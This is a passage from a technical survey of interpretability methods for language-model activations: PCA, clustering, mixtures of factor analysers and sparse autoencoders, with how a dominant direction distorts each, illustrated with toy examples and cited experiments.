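Variance can come from features of the output that have little to do with the answer, as well as from vector length, massive activations and the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues studied this in LLaMA-7B-Chat with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They took the last token's activation at layer 12, where activations change sharply between neighbouring layers, and removed each example's deviation from the mean along PC1. They then let the model continue from the edited activation,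 always choosing the most likely next token.

They counted 87% of the answers as unchanged in content. Most of the changes were in formatting. Of the responses, 62% had a stock opening such as "Sure!" added, removed or altered, 21% had other changes of wording, and 17% were identical. In an example they describe in detail, the model reasoned through every option instead of answering directly when they removed the top three components. Removing the top ten changed little more. The same edits at layers 6 and 20 did not change the final answers.

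The direction with the most variance therefore affected how the model presented its answer more than which answer it gave. However, the main text reports no comparison with removing random directions, so any disturbance at layer 12 might have caused some of the rewording. The evidence that the second and third components help turn reasoning into a conclusion is weaker still, because it comes only from worked examples.

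PCA measures how much activations vary along a direction, but not how sensitive later layers are to it. For small changes, a direction's typical effect on the output is its standard deviation multiplied by that sensitivity. A direction with a standard deviation of 3 and a sensitivity of 0.1 has a typical effect of 0.3, while one with a standard deviation of 1 and a sensitivity of 1 has a typical effect of 1, even though PCA ranks the first direction higher.

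Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, provide an unusually clean test because they knew what the model ought to represent. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track a "belief", the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They calculated the correct belief at each position, then used linear regression to try to predict it from the top k principal components of Qwen-3-1.7B's activations. They chose the top components to restrict the search to features that the model uses.

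They tested that assumption by running the model on one sequence and replacing its scores on the top eight components with those from another. At most layers, the model's prediction moved towards the one appropriate to the second sequence, so the top components were enough to steer it. But in sequences where the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, replacing the scores at layers 0 to 2 did not shift the prediction this way, even though the belief was already easy to read there. Replacing the entire activation didn't either, presumably because later attention blocks could collect the same information from earlier tokens. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable, but none of the replacements had the intended effect on the prediction.

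They also tested a cruder prediction based only on the latest symbol. It was easy to read from the top eight components in both kinds of sequence they compared, but replacing it had almost no effect on the model's predictions in the slow, noisy sequences. So a quantity can be easy to read from high-variance components even if it has little influence on what the model predicts.

Research on *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, gives one reason not to ignore low-variance directions. Unlearned models often regain that knowledge after a little further training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran PCA on Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward activations on the material to be forgotten. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the top components. Retraining the model on some of that material often undid more than 90%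 of the change along the top components, while changes along minor components lasted better.

They derived an approximate formula for this. After T steps of retraining, the fraction undone along a component with variance σ² is

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If 95% of the change has been undone along one component, only about 3% has been undone along another with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats training as nearly linear, so it is more useful for the trend than for exact predictions.

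Xiao and colleagues then left the mean and the top components out of the quantity that unlearning is meant to change, which pushed the edits into the remaining directions. For comparison, they left out an equal number of middle components or random directions instead. They unlearned two sets of questions, one on cybersecurity and one on biology, then retrained on 80% of each set and tested on the other 20%. Lower accuracy means more remained forgotten.

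| Directions left out | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and top components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle components | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random directions | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

When the edits avoided the top components, accuracy after retraining was five to six points lower on cybersecurity and about three points lower on biology. The rise in accuracy during retraining exaggerates the benefit on cybersecurity, because the model whose edits avoided the top components started from a higher score. General ability was almost the same in all cases. This is good evidence that low-variance directions matter for whether an edit lasts, but it does not show that the model stores the knowledge there.

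Kang and colleagues' results also show a difference between how much variance a component explains and how useful it is. They averaged each solution's activations over its tokens, joined the averages from all layers into one long vector, and ran PCA on 50,000 solutions. The top five or ten components explained more than 90% of the variance. GPT-5 suggested a name for each end of a component based on the most extreme examples, and Kang and colleagues called the components a basis of "skills". For each component, they fine-tuned the model on the 25,000 solutions nearest one end and, separately, on the 25,000 nearest the other.

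A component's rank by variance was a poor guide to how useful it was for selecting solutions. With Llama, 25,000 randomly selected solutions gave an average score of 40.7% on three mathematics benchmarks, while solutions from the two ends of PC1 gave 42.2% and 41.6%. The best result, 45.1%, came from the negative end of PC8, which GPT-5 had labelled "speculative, ad hoc reasoning". With Qwen, both ends of PC1 did worse than random selection, and the best result came from PC4.

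The results are less convincing as evidence that each direction is a skill. The two halves for each component make up the whole pool, so if one half is better than a random sample, the other should usually be worse. With Llama, both halves beat the random sample for nine of the ten components. Training on more uniform solutions might help regardless of the direction, or the random sample might have been a poor one. Steering Llama's activations either way along PC1 also increased the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts, from 71.0% to as much as 75.8% in one direction and 74.2% in the other. The entropy measured on its correct answers moved in opposite directions, so the sign of the steering had some effect. Kang and colleagues describe PCA as a first basis that may miss non-linear structure, and say the labels are sometimes coarse.

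### How many components to keep

The usual rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. When one direction dominates the variance, this rule can discard nearly everything of interest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even a 99% cut-off keeps only PC1. Applying the cut-off to the content variance avoids this problem, but the percentage is still arbitrary.

A *permutation null* instead estimates how much variance each component would have if the coordinates were unrelated. One shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens, independently of the other coordinates, which preserves its variance but breaks its correlations with them. One then runs PCA on the shuffled data, repeats both steps many times, and keeps the real components whose variance exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled values at the same rank. The comparison matters most in small samples. Even if every coordinate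 is independent noise with the same variance, PC1 will have about four times the average variance when there are as many tokens as coordinates, and about 1.2 times when there are a hundred times as many tokens.

This test can reject a dominant direction. In a large sample with the same proportions as the toy data, the real variances would be close to 9, 2 and 0, and the shuffled ones close to 9, 1 and 1. PC2 passes because it depends on a correlation between two coordinates, but PC1 fails because it is a single coordinate and shuffling doesn't change its variance. A common version of the rule stops at the first component that fails, so it would keep no components here. The same would happen with a rogue dimension in a real model. Rotating the data first would let PC1 pass.

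Shuffling individual tokens also removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens in a text, so a component can pass the test because of drift alone. Shifting each coordinate's whole sequence by a different random amount preserves most of that similarity and gives a fairer comparison. With millions of tokens, even tiny correlations pass, so the test is better at excluding noise than at finding components that matter.

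When the components serve a specific purpose, one can choose how many to keep by testing several numbers on held-out data. Dai and colleagues did this for a hidden Markov model with three states. With nine components, they could predict the belief well only at early and late layers. With 243, about 12% of the language model's 2,048 dimensions, the prediction was nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards. Xiao and colleagues tested leaving out 2 to 32 directions. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining stayed between 31% and 33%. On biology, it was 36.7% with two directions left out but between 24% and 26% with four or more. The right number depends on the quantity of interest as well as the spectrum of variances.

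## Clusters and regions of activation space

Clustering describes an activation by its location, whereas PCA describes it by its scores along directions that run through the whole space. In clustering, a component is the centre of a group of nearby activations, or the region around that centre. An activation can have any score along each direction, but it usually belongs to only one region. Regions therefore suit mutually exclusive properties, such as the language of a text, better than properties that combine.

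### K-means on the toy data

K-means divides activations into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. It looks for the groups and centres that minimise

Σᵢ Σ ‖x − νᵢ‖²

where νᵢ is the centre of group i and the inner sum runs over the activations x in that group. At the minimum, as Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) set out in *SplInterp*, each centre is the mean of its group and each activation belongs to the group with the nearest centre. The standard algorithm starts from k guesses. It assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the mean of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

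With two clusters, the best split of the toy data is by background. The centres are (7, 1, 1) and (13, 1, 1), and every activation has a squared distance of 2 from its centre. Splitting by task gives the centres (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) and a squared distance of 9. These distances equal the variances from PCA, because a split removes the variance of whatever it separates and leaves the rest. K-means therefore favours the background because it has the larger variance, which is also why PCA ranks it first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves only two distinct points, (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the split by task has no error.

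The algorithm can still end at the split by task. Suppose the starting centres are (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2). Each of the other two activations is closer to the centre from its own task, so the algorithm groups by task. Every activation is then at a squared distance of 9 from its own updated centre and 17 from the other, so the algorithm stops. Of the six possible pairs of starting activations, two lead to the split by task and four to the split by background. Researchers usually try several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error, so here they would discard the split by task.

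A larger k doesn't produce a component for each task. With four clusters, every activation has its own centre and the error is zero, but task A is split between two clusters. Ten backgrounds combined with ten tasks would need a hundred centres.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found something similar with two languages. They clustered tokens from English and Mandarin text together, then measured how much a sentence and its translation overlapped in the clusters they occupied, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Averaged over layers, the overlap in Qwen3-8B was 0.24 for translations and 0.20 for random pairs. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, it was 0.14 for both. Even in Qwen, most of the clusters a sentence occupied changed with its language, although some of them reflected grammar or spelling, which a translation can't preserve.

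### What the distance measure and the number of clusters decide

Ordinary k-means uses Euclidean distance, which doesn't change when the same vector is subtracted from every activation, so neither centring nor a constant offset of any size affects it. *Spherical* k-means uses cosine similarity, which is much like rescaling every activation to length 1 before clustering, so centring matters a great deal. The table gives the average squared distance for the two splits of the toy data after different preparations.

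| Preparation | Split by background | Split by task | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or centring only | 2 | 9 | Background |
| Rescaling to length 1 | 0.025 | 0.004 | Task |
| Centring, then rescaling to length 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Background |
| Standardising each coordinate | 2 | 1 | Task |
| Whitening | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Removing PC1 | 2 | 0 | Task |

Rescaling the raw activations favours grouping by task, as it did with PCA. After centring, all four activations have the same length, so rescaling changes little. Standardising favours the task only because the task takes up two coordinates and the background takes up one. The researcher's choice of preparation therefore partly determines the groups, even without labels.

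Massive activations do less damage to k-means than one might expect from their share of the variance. In the earlier example, where one token in 128 was 100 times as far out as the rest, separating that token removes almost 99% of the variance, so two clusters would only split the first token from the others. With a thousand clusters, the massive activations may take up only one or a few centres, leaving the others for ordinary tokens. A background that varies from token to token is harder to handle, because it can split every cluster.

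The background can also interfere after clustering. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that finds groups of tokens by the signs of their activations' coordinates, then merges groups that represent the same thing. Merging groups with similar signs failed because a bias common to the whole residual stream made all the groups look alike. The method instead ignores the activations at this stage and compares the groups' members. It merges two groups if the tokens they share make up at least 90% of their union. Unrelated groups overlap by about 0.4% on this measure. Lowering the 90% threshold gives fewer, coarser groups, much as lowering k does in k-means.

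The choice of k depends on what is being clustered. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses Euclidean k-means with 1,000 clusters for single tokens and 50 for vectors that summarise a whole input, and treats each centre as a concept vector. It chooses both numbers from an *elbow curve*, a plot of error against k, by finding the point where adding clusters stops reducing the error much. It uses labels to evaluate the clusters, matching each labelled concept to the cluster that best detects it on validation data. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) runs k-means separately on every layer and uses GPT-4o to label the clusters.

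The choice of distance can also affect what the clusters are useful for. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses k-means to initialise a learned list of centres. Initialising with ordinary k-means gave components that influenced the model's predictions more, while spherical k-means gave components with more coherent meanings.

### Regions with their own directions

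A cluster's centre doesn't describe how activations vary within the cluster. Budd and colleagues studied autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it. They found that the most accurate autoencoder with a separate linear rule for each region of the space uses regions much like those of k-means, with a separate PCA inside each one.

A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA) is a probabilistic model built on the same idea. Ghahramani and Hinton described it in 1996, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. For an activation in region k, the model is

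x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector μₖ is the region's centre. The matrix Wₖ has R columns, called loadings, which are directions of variation within that region. The vector z contains R coordinates, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate of the activation, with variances that all regions share. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of those noise variances, the activations in region k form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

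Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The cloud can be long in up to R directions and is thin in the others. Each region also has a weight πₖ, its expected share of all activations under the model.

Shafran and colleagues begin by running k-means and using its centres as the μₖ. They give every region the same weight, fill the loadings with random numbers and set the noise variances to 1. Gradient descent then adjusts all of these together to maximise the average over activations of

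log Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where N is the Gaussian density. The shape of a region now matters as well as its centre, so an activation can be a long way from μₖ and still fit region k well if it lies along that region's loadings.

Starting from completely random centres took 38,880 steps to converge and often led to poor solutions. Starting from k-means took 28,008 steps. Starting from randomly chosen activations took 26,136 steps but fitted the data less well than starting from k-means.

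After training, the *responsibility* of region k for an activation is the probability that the activation came from that region:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

If two regions have equal weights and the activation is nine times as likely under the first, the responsibilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The model also estimates the local coordinates:

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

This resembles a projection of x − μₖ onto the loadings, with some shrinkage for noise. For example, if a region's only loading contributes a variance of 2 along one coordinate, and the noise variance there is 0.1, the offset is 2/2.1, or about 95%, of the deviation along that coordinate. The reconstruction is the sum of μₖ + Wₖẑₖ over all regions, weighted by responsibility. When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the reconstruction is approximately that region's centre plus a local offset.

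In the toy data, either the centre or the offset can hold the task. Suppose there are two regions, each with one loading. If the regions are the two backgrounds, the centre gives the background and the offset gives the task. These roles swap if the regions are the two tasks. Both versions can reconstruct all four activations exactly. With the same small amount of noise in both, the first version makes each activation about 2.1 times as likely, because its clouds are shorter (a standard deviation of √2 along the loading instead of 3). Maximum likelihood would therefore put the background in the centre and the task in the offset, so searching only the centres for task-linked components would miss the task.

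Real models seem to use both the centres and the local offsets. In Shafran and colleagues' benchmark tests on Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone were enough to isolate an entity's continent, but isolating the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question also required the offsets.

### Only the subspace is determined

The data can determine the span of Wₖ, the subspace of all combinations of its columns, but not the individual columns. For any rotation Q, (WₖQ)(WₖQ)ᵀ = WₖWₖᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the loadings WₖQ give the same covariance and fit the data equally well. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the same local variation as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. PCA would choose axes by variance where the variances differ, but the MFA's likelihood has no such rule. One could run PCA inside each region afterwards, but PCA's convention would then determine the axes.

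A label for a single loading therefore describes an axis that another training run might not produce. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and use a different test to assess whether a local offset is interpretable. For a given activation, they take the ten activations closest to it in the local coordinates and the ten farthest away, then check whether it shares a clear concept with the first group that is weak or absent in the second. Rotating the loadings doesn't change distances between local coordinates, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

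### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region. They first ran k-means on a sample of 4 million activations, then trained each mixture on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of varied text. The largest mixtures contain 32,000 centres and 320,000 loadings, but a typical decomposition uses only one centre and ten local coordinates.

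GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of regions as narrow or broad after reading 25 text passages that fitted each one well. Narrow regions cover a particular token or form, such as the word "National", while broad regions cover a theme, such as film genres. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions in both models. Gemma's mixtures shifted towards narrow regions as they grew, but most of Llama's regions remained broad even in a mixture of 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, possibly because the models differ in normalisation and attention.

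The local offsets add detail to both kinds of region. Steering Llama towards the centre of the "National" region made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One of the region's loadings promoted sports leagues, and another promoted committees and congresses. In the film region, the centre promoted genres in general, while separate loadings promoted fantasy, television and detective stories. To steer towards a centre, the researchers moved the activation part of the way there, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ. In a test on Gemma, treating the centre as a direction and adding a multiple of μₖ was only about half as effective.

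The labels for regions are more reliable than the labels for loadings. Three people agreed perfectly with each other and with the language model about whether 29 regions were narrow or broad. People agreed much less about whether 58 loadings were about meaning or form, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The finding that narrow regions vary more in form and broad ones more in meaning therefore depends on uncertain labels, and the axes being labeled are partly arbitrary.

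Specht and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each cluster was best explained by the current token, the next token or both. The current token alone best explained over 93% of the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96% in Qwen3-8B. Clusters of single tokens may therefore be poorly suited to finding tasks, which usually extend over a whole prompt.

### A small sparse autoencoder that sorts sentences

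One way to find components that reflect more than token identity is to average activations over longer stretches of text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to identify the kinds of steps that "thinking" models write as they work through a problem before answering. They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on 12,102 exam questions, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained SAEs on the averages.

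These SAEs were deliberately tiny, with 5 to 50 features and at most three active on any sentence. By comparison, the activations of even one of the smaller models had 1,536 coordinates. The number of features was meant to match the number of reasoning steps, and the limit of three reflected the assumption that a sentence serves one to three functions.

Venhoff and colleagues call this subspace clustering, which groups points by the flat, low-dimensional surface they lie near instead of by their nearest centre. There are 455 ways to choose three of the 15 features, and each choice defines one such surface. The SAE assigns every sentence to a surface and records its position there. With so few features, the SAE has to learn directions that account for a lot of variance across many sentences rather than incidental detail. The researchers then group sentences by their strongest feature alone,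 which reduces the 455 possible combinations to 15 groups.

Budd and colleagues make the connection to k-means exact by showing that an autoencoder limited to one feature at a time, always at the same strength, has the k-means objective. An SAE also allows strengths to vary and features to combine. Its features keep the same direction wherever they occur, unlike the loadings of an MFA, which each belong to a single region. Keeping directions fixed loses some accuracy. On 100 two-dimensional points from three clusters, the SAE's error was lower than that of k-means but higher than that of k-means with a local principal component in each cluster.

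Venhoff and colleagues chose the number of features by using language models to score whether the categories were easy to apply, fitted their sentences well and differed from each other. The average score rose with the number of categories, but more slowly beyond around 10 to 20, and the final SAEs had 5 to 15. The ten categories for the smallest model included algebraic manipulation, arithmetic, declaring an answer and "Legal Findings and Conclusions", though the last sounds more like an exam subject than a type of reasoning. For another model, a person named 15 categories from the raw sentences without seeing the automatic labels. Eight of the person's names matched those labels fully and six partly. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and the language model the reasoning step, so some categories may combine the two.

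The shared background seems to be present in these features too. The cosine similarities between the SAEs' feature directions were close to 1, as one would expect from cluster centres with a large common part and a small distinctive part, like the raw toy activations. The similarities were too uniform to help choose between SAEs, so the researchers relied on the language model's judgements of whether categories were distinct. The high similarities also weaken their evidence that the categories are stable. When they retrained one SAE with different seeds, 93% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, but that threshold is easy to pass if all the directions are nearly parallel.

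### Real groups or a continuum?

K-means returns k clusters even if the data has no distinct groups. If activations were spread evenly along a line, two clusters would cut the line in half and explain 75% of the variance, and ten would explain 99%. Clusters are distinct groups if activations are dense inside them and sparse between them.

Reconstruction error alone rarely shows whether activations form distinct clusters. For a smooth cloud with m dimensions, the k-means error falls roughly in proportion to k^(−2/m) once k is large. On an ordinary plot this curve drops steeply and then flattens, so it can seem to have an elbow even though no number of clusters is special. Shafran and colleagues' reconstruction errors look much like this. At layer 6 of Gemma, the k-means error was 1.53 with 1,000 centres, 1.27 with 8,000 and 1.10 with 32,000, a drop of 6–7% for each doubling. A smooth cloud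 of about 20 dimensions would produce the same pattern, but groups nested inside larger groups might too. The errors therefore don't prove that there is a continuum, but they also provide no evidence that the number of centres has reached the number of clusters in a fixed, compact set.

Variation inside the regions is also evidence against compact clusters. In all four layers, an MFA with 1,000 regions reconstructed activations at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centres, because the MFA also modelled a few directions of continuous variation in each region.

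Neighbouring regions often cover parts of the same theme. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from their 8,000-region mixtures and asked a language model whether each shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. The main text gives no figure for regions paired at random, so it is unclear how much of this overlap is due to chance. Larger mixtures didn't consistently improve steering, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra regions may mainly split broad concepts into smaller pieces.

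Specht and colleagues' method can leave activations out of every cluster, which makes it a more direct test. They rescaled 100,000 activations to length 1 and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together. They then applied HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and labels everything else as noise. Across nine models, the median share of tokens in any cluster was only 45%. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones. The clusters that did form were not sharply divided, with a median separation of 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1.

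The true share of activations that belong to real groups could be higher or lower than 45%. A cluster needed at least 50 tokens, so rarer groups would have counted as noise, and a larger sample might reveal them. But UMAP can also create gaps in continuous data, which would make the 45% too high. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on artificial activations drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If nearly as many of those fell into clusters, the method would be creating most of the groups.

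Clusters can be useful even if they divide a continuum with no gaps. Venhoff and colleagues used their categories to decide how to steer a model that had not been trained to reason, at the points where its next word differed from the thinking model's. For two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 20–28% when they chose the category at random. The categories therefore carried useful information about what to do next. But if there are no gaps between clusters, their number and boundaries depend on the method's settings, and two activations on either side of a boundary may be more alike than two in the same cluster.

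## Sparse dictionaries and how a dominant direction distorts them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few of its thousands of features, which places it between k-means and PCA. How well it separates shared background from task-linked content depends on how training enforces sparsity.

### The encoder, the decoder and two kinds of sparsity

Sparse dictionaries are older than language models. In 1997 Olshausen and Field proposed that the visual cortex might use sparse coding with more directions than dimensions. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language-model activations, and others have since trained them on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

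The encoder computes the amount of every feature from the activation x:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

E has one row of weights per feature, b is the offset, c is a learned adjustment for each feature, and σ sets some of the amounts to zero. The decoder combines the features using the general equation from the first section. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset together to reduce the squared error.

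In an SAE with an *L1 penalty*, σ sets only the negative amounts to zero, and training minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The directions must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the amounts. The penalty also makes the remaining amounts too small. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that if the directions are at right angles and the correct amount is a, the best amount is a − λ, or zero if a is below λ. A uniform penalty therefore removes small components first. With λ = 2, a background amount of 13 becomes 11, but a task amount of 2 becomes 0.

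A *TopK* SAE has no penalty, so large amounts add nothing extra to the loss. Its σ keeps the k largest amounts for each token and sets the rest to zero. Two variants let the number of active features differ between tokens. BatchTopK keeps the largest amounts across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. L0 is the average number of active features per token.

### What sparsity does to the toy data

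The toy activations were (7, 2, 0) and (13, 2, 0) for task A, and (7, 0, 2) and (13, 0, 2) for task B. All the dictionaries in this table reconstruct them exactly. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the amounts, averaged over the activations, with every direction scaled to length 1.

| Dictionary | Offset | Active features per token | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three axes | None | 2 | 12 |
| Background axis, (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2) | None | 1.5 | 10.3 |
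| One direction per activation | None | 1 | 10.2 |
| Three axes | (7, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 5 |
| One direction per activation | (7, 0, 0) | 1 | 4.2 |

Without an offset, the three intended axes do worst on both measures. As in the first section, adding the background to the task features makes the dictionary sparser. The resulting "task A" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the background.

An offset of (7, 0, 0) removes the part of the background that every activation shares. The folded dictionary can no longer reconstruct (0, 2, 0), because that would require a negative amount of background, and the three axes become a good solution again. This works only while the dictionary is small. With a fourth direction, dictionaries that have a separate feature for each combination of background and task score better on both measures, and k-means with four clusters gives the same solution.

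### Absorption, hedging and the wrong number of features

The folded dictionary is an example of *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of what a general one represents. The background feature is off for (7, 2, 0), even though the background is present. In a language model, a feature for words beginning with L might fire on most such words but not on "lion", because a "lion" feature already includes that information. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how often this happened for first letters in GPT-2. Even in the best of three ordinary kinds of SAE, 21% of the time the main features for a letter were all below the benchmark's threshold while another feature represented much of the information about that letter.

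*Feature hedging* happens when a dictionary has too few features and mixes correlated ones to reduce its error. If the toy dictionary had only two directions, one for each task, both would have to include the background.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that too low an L0 has a similar effect. They generated activations from 50 known features at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. These mixtures had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features when also limited to five at a time, so training moves the SAE away from the correct features. In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct features and set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of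 2. Each feature gained a positive amount of the features it tended to occur with and a negative amount of those it tended to occur without.

The same thing happens in the toy data. With k = 1, a dictionary of the three axes keeps only the background and leaves a squared error of 4. A dictionary with one mixed direction per task leaves an average error of about 0.3, but each of those directions has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the background.

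Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few SAE features also performed best near that L0. The curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is more useful for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

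### How a dominant direction hides error

A dominant direction also makes it hard to tell how good an SAE is, because if the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the total FVU (see the first section). In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, PC1 accounted for less than 0.3% of the squared error, and the approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in every model they checked.

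| Model | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen rank best of the six by total variance but worst by content variance. Those for Gemma-2-9B rank worst by total variance.

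### Endless ways to build PC1

Suppose an activation consists only of PC1, so that x = av, where v is PC1's direction. One feature along v can rebuild it with an amount of a. Two tilted features can do so equally well:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction at right angles to v. If both amounts are a ÷ (2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90°. When k is at least 2, TopK does not favor any of these solutions over the others. Two training runs can therefore both reconstruct PC1 perfectly with features that hardly resemble each other. Delisle and Tan call such features *tiles*.

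Tiles can also seem far more important than they are. If a = 100 and cos θ = 0.25, each tile has an amount of 200. Removing both tiles leaves a squared error of 10,000, the error from losing PC1. Removing only one leaves 40,000, because nothing cancels the other tile's u part.

To look for this in real SAEs, Delisle and Tan measured each feature's importance as the rise in the language model's loss when that feature was set to zero in the reconstruction. They also trained SAEs with different seeds and counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing just one feature could raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17%, so a researcher would naturally start by interpreting the most important features, which are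 the least reproducible.

Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Half of the dictionaries also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these recurred in every run. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to represent the content. Allowing 128 active features in GPT-2, or doubling the dictionary size, did not reduce the number of tiles.

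An experiment by Delisle and Tan gives direct evidence that broken cancellation causes much of the damage. They removed only the part of each important feature orthogonal to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This produced 88–100% of the loss increase from removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Charging for large amounts

If TopK permits tiles because it doesn't penalize large amounts, an L1 penalty on the sum of the amounts should discourage them. When directions have length 1, the amounts must sum to at least the length of the activation they rebuild, and they sum to exactly that length only if every active feature points along the activation. The amounts for the two tiles above sum to 400, while a single feature along PC1 needs an amount of 100.

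Delisle and Tan added a penalty of β times the sum of the amounts to the TopK objective for GPT-2. As β rose from 0 to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 14.8%, 52.1% and 94.9%. The number of active features and the content error changed by less than 1%, so measuring reconstruction error would not have revealed that the important features had become more reproducible.

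Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50 at the highest penalty, and their total number rose from 65 to about 1,300. They became similar from run to run, even in the parts unrelated to PC1, instead of being replaced by the single PC1 feature that the argument predicts. The experiment therefore shows that the sparsity objective matters, but the explanation that one direction replaces many tiles is incomplete.

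The right penalty also depends on the training set-up. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the same β of 0.3 left only 0.05 features active per token on average, and the SAE explained none of the content variance. SAEs that used only the L1 penalty, without TopK, were more dependable, and 95–100% of their top 50 features recurred in each of the eight models Delisle and Tan tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had much the same problem as TopK.

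Another option is to initialize one feature along PC1 and then train as usual. In GPT-2, this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised sharing among the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%, but the content error rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Removing PC1, or shrinking it

Delisle and Tan's main fix is to *bypass* PC1. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction before it returns to the language model. The language model still receives the large values it depends on, but the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct them. For an existing SAE, they suggest the simpler fix of excluding from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01, which leaves out 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features.

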